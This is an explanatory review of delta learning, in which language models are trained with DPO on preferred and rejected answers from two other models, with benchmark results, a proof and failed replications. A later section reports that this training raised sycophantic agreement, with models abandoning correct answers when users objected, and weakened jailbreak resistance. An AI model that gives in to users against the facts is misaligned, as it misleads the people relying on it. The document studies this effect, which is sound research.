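Training the student to copy the weak answers lowered its score by 7.8 points, but pairing the same answers with worse ones improved it slightly. The improvements are small. In the second experiment, half the gain came from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where the score rose by 1.8 points. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between repeated IFEval runs of one model. The drop after reversing the pairs supports the result, because it suggests that the order mattered and not just the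 extra training.

The third experiment had larger effects. Geng and colleagues started from the Tülu 3 8B model after supervised fine-tuning and replaced its usual preference data. The standard recipe collects answers from many models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and scoring them with GPT-4o costs about $10,000. The replacement took all the preferred answers from one small model and the rejected answers from an even smaller one, with no judge to score them. The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks.

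| Preference data | Preferred model's own average | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Standard Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the standard data. Its lead of 0.4 points comes entirely from AlpacaEval, and without that benchmark both students average 66.1.

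That pair is not the best evidence that a student can beat its source, though. Qwen 3B was roughly equal to the student on average but stronger on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and those seven account for about 85% of the student's total gain. In competition mathematics, for example, the student rose from 31.2 to 42.6, still far below Qwen 3B's 63.1.

The 1.5B pair gives more convincing evidence despite its smaller gain. The model whose answers were preferred was weaker than the student on nine benchmarks, and the student improved on eight of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student's score rose from 76.0 to 79.8 by learning to prefer the answers of a model that scored 66.2.

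Model size also worked well as a substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels that ranked the 3B model's response above the 1.5B model's, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average of 62.9.

### Learning the difference between two models

When one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the best-fitting scores are a log ratio of probabilities, as they were for best-of-N pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out that the score of an answer y is then

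r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)) + constant,

where p₊(y) is the probability that the preferred model writes y and p₋(y) the probability that the rejected model does. The score measures how much more typical an answer is of one model than of the other.

Suppose the preferred model solves a problem 50% of the time, the rejected model 25% and the student 60%. Perfect imitation would bring the student down to 50%. Under DPO with β = 1 and unlimited data, its odds of being right are multiplied by

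(0.50 / 0.50) / (0.25 / 0.75) = 3,

if we treat all correct answers as equivalent, and all wrong ones too. The student's odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, which means it now solves the problem 82% of the time. The multiplier depends only on the other two models, so the student can improve even though it started out better than both.

The same calculation applies to any feature, including irrelevant ones. If the preferred model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the rejected model in 30%, training multiplies the student's odds of using them by 9.3. A student that used them half the time would then use them 90% of the time. In log-odds, the shift towards bullet points in this example is about twice the shift towards correct answers.

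#### Three headings over two

Geng and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation with bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average before training.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

After learning to prefer three headings to two, the student turned nearly every word into a heading. A person who prefers three headings to two may well dislike 81, but no comparison in the data showed this. Every pair favoured more headings, and when comparisons are unanimous, DPO's logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens. The experiment confirms that a student can go far beyond its data, but this is an improvement only if more of the preferred feature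 is still better.

### A proof for linear classifiers

Geng and colleagues also prove that a student can learn from two models that are both less accurate than it is. The proof covers a much simpler task, in which each model labels points as 0 or 1.

1. The points x are random, with a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. A flat boundary through the origin separates the two true labels, and θ* is the direction perpendicular to it. Each model has its own direction, and its error rate is the angle between that direction and θ*, divided by 180°.
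2. Two models label each point. The student raises the log-probability of the better model's label and lowers that of the worse model's. If the labels agree, the two changes cancel. If they differ, the student's weights move by a multiple of (y₊ − y₋) · x, whatever the student itself predicted.
3. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction θ₊ − θ₋, where θ₊ and θ₋ are the directions of the better and worse model, scaled to length 1.
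4. The part of this step that lies along θ* has size cos(angle of θ₊) − cos(angle of θ₋). It is positive because the better model has the smaller angle, even if both angles are larger than the student's.
5. The rest of the step comes from the two models' errors. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's own errors, so at first they barely affect its accuracy.

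The proof then shows that training on random batches stays close enough to this average path. In the paper's example, the student is 80% accurate and the other two models are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of pairs with those lower accuracies can improve the student.

However, the improvement in this example is tiny. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, stopping at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80% to 80.2%. Training about twice as long brings it back to 80%. With unlimited training, the student's direction becomes θ₊ − θ₋ and its accuracy falls to 57%, below both of the models it learned from. As with the headings, the comparisons provide a useful direction but don't determine when to stop training.

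The assumption about errors is the hardest to justify for language models. Mistakes that the two labelling models share do no harm, because subtracting one model from the other removes them. Mistakes that the student shares with the better model but not with the worse one are harmful, because every step reinforces them. This overlap is rare when errors are random, but language models trained on similar text don't make random errors.

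### Which pairs help

To see how much the gap matters, Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu student on answers from all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. They used GPT-4o to rate each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The quality of the preferred answers mattered too, but mainly when it was well below the student's level.

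The student got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model. During training, it became less likely to produce either the preferred or the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop in likelihood is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student learns to avoid good answers.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes instead that the quality of the preferred answer matters most. Its experiments varied one answer in each pair and held the other fixed. Improving the preferred answer also widens the gap between the two, so that part of the test can't show whether the answer's quality or the gap is responsible. Making the rejected answer worse widens the gap too. If that had little effect, the gap may already have been past the point where Geng and colleagues' results levelled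 off. The paper also argues that DPO behaves much like imitation when the student writes the rejected answers, which would make the quality of the preferred ones decisive.

Model size can be a poor guide to which answer is better. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) took seven pairs of models and checked labels that preferred the larger model's answer against known correct answers. For most prompts both answers were wrong, and 17.6% to 23.6% of answer pairs had one right and one wrong answer. Among those, the larger model was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. Training on one search pair, with a 7B model's answers preferred over a 3B model's, did not improve a stronger student.

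### OLMo 3 and reasoning models

The OLMo 3 team used delta learning in a full-scale model, but took the preferred answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected answers, and both models reasoned at length before answering. After supervised fine-tuning, the 32B version of OLMo 3 scored lower than Qwen3 32B on 15 of 17 benchmarks.

Training OLMo 3 further to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers nevertheless made it worse. DPO on the pairs raised its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7 and on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 75.8 to 81.9, while IFEval fell from 83.9 to 80.6. It still trailed Qwen3 32B on 13 of the 17 benchmarks. These results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn from comparisons that include answers it no longer benefits from imitating, but not that it can overtake the model that wrote those answers.

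In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the method with weaker sources. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, to prefer s1-7B's answers to s1-3B's. This improved its mathematics about as much as training on right and wrong answers from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Training it to imitate s1-7B made its mathematics worse.

A second test raises doubts about where the gain comes from. The same researchers took answers from Nemotron-4B and paired them in every combination of right and wrong. The student scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, improving even when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. They conclude that much of the useful information is in the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. But pairs of two right answers from the same model also helped, and it isn't obvious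 what made one better than the other. Some of the gain may come from training on any pairs of this kind, and a control with random labels would have helped to test that.

### Unwanted differences

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, failed to reproduce the main result. They took a preference dataset that the developers of OLMo 2 had built from many models' answers, ranked by a model judge, and replaced the answers with ones from one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised the average score of OLMo 2 1B by 4.8 points, while the replacements lowered it by 0.1 points on average across five pairs of models. Six other students gained an average of 2.2 points from the original data and lost 0.4 from answers by Qwen3 4B and 0.6B.

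They attribute this to irrelevant features that identify the model. If the preferred model's answers have some feature with probability p₊ and the rejected model's with probability p₋, guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

½ + ½ · |p₊ − p₋|.

For the bullet points above, that is 75%. More answers from the same two models wouldn't change this. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and equation markers, distinguished preferred from rejected answers well for one pair of models and perfectly for another. Students trained on single-pair data also ranked their training pairs more accurately but did worse on benchmarks.

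When Curci and colleagues used nine models instead of two, still without a judge, three of four students improved more than they had with single pairs. Gemma 2 2B gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8, but the original data had raised its score by 3.8. These results are consistent with their explanation, but removing the formatting differences and training again would have tested it more directly.

The rejected answers may also have been too strong. All three pairs that lowered OLMo 2 1B's average used a rejected model far better than the student at GSM8K (67.5% or 79.5%, compared with 51.9%). This resembles the failure of the 72B-over-14B pair. The two pairs with rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B raised the average by 0.5 and 0.7 points, far less than the original data did. Geng and colleagues had matched OLMo 2's own preference data when training its 7B model (55.0 to 54.8), so the method can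 work in this model family.

#### Agreement with the user

The student can also learn an undesirable behavior that rarely appears in the data. Blank and colleagues measured *sycophantic agreement*, in which a model answers a factual question correctly but changes its answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, and objected to the answers in 11 ways.

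OLMo 3 7B gave in to users 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Training only on pairs that preferred Qwen3 32B's response to Qwen3 0.6B's raised the rate to 35%, and reversing those pairs lowered it to 0.6%. The larger Qwen model is 22.5 times as likely to give in as the smaller one. But the preference data contain almost no conversations like those in the test. Blank and colleagues found only 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed a model giving in.

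They then trained 15 students on different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other preference-training methods, including IPO and SimPO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, so IPO's fixed target for the gap in log-probabilities didn't prevent the problem. Imitating the preferred answers raised the rate by less than half as much as DPO did, which fits the idea that the student learns the difference between the two models.

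Data from more varied models, ranked by GPT, had a weaker effect on OLMo 3. The standard Tülu 3 preference data slightly lowered the rate, but replacing its answers with answers from the two Qwen3 models more than doubled the rate.

Geng and colleagues saw a possible case of the same problem in safety tests. Their best pair lowered the student's average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 90.1 to 74.7. They point out that the preferred Qwen model in this pair is easier to jailbreak than the rejected one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama pair lowered resistance to 82.0 even though its preferred model is harder to jailbreak. The standard Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts shared by all three datasets may be partly responsible.

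### Beating the judge

In these experiments, the student wrote better answers than its source, as measured by benchmarks or separate judges. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the separate question of whether a student can also *judge* better than its judge. They used a small model in place of a human judge and a larger one in place of a future system that people can't reliably evaluate. They trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new data, and trained the larger model on those imperfect labels.

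They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − judge) / (student trained on correct labels − judge).

Suppose the judge picks the better of two answers 65% of the time, and the large model would reach 75% if it trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 67% after training on the judge's labels, it is more accurate than the judge but has closed only 20% of the gap between 65% and 75%.

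*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that large students often recovered more than half the gap on standard language tasks but rarely more than 20% in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues trained the student to generate the text of the reward-modelling data before showing it any of the judge's labels. This raised the share recovered by about 10–20%, even when they gave the comparison model the same extra training.

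A student can be more accurate than its judge only if its predictions differ from the judge's labels, since a student flexible enough to reproduce every label would also reproduce every mistake. For regression, where models predict numbers, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, the student's error is lower than the judge's by at least the difference between the student's predictions and the judge's labels. For example, if the judge's mean squared error is 0.10 and the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the judge's labels is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07.

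Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels work by bringing out what the student already learned in pre-training, its initial training on large amounts of text. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically for reward models, using small two-layer networks. The idea is also a plausible explanation for delta learning. A student that solves more GSM8K problems after training on answers from a model worse at them has probably become more reliable at methods it had already learned. If so, weak pairs should help much less with problems for which the student had not learned any method.
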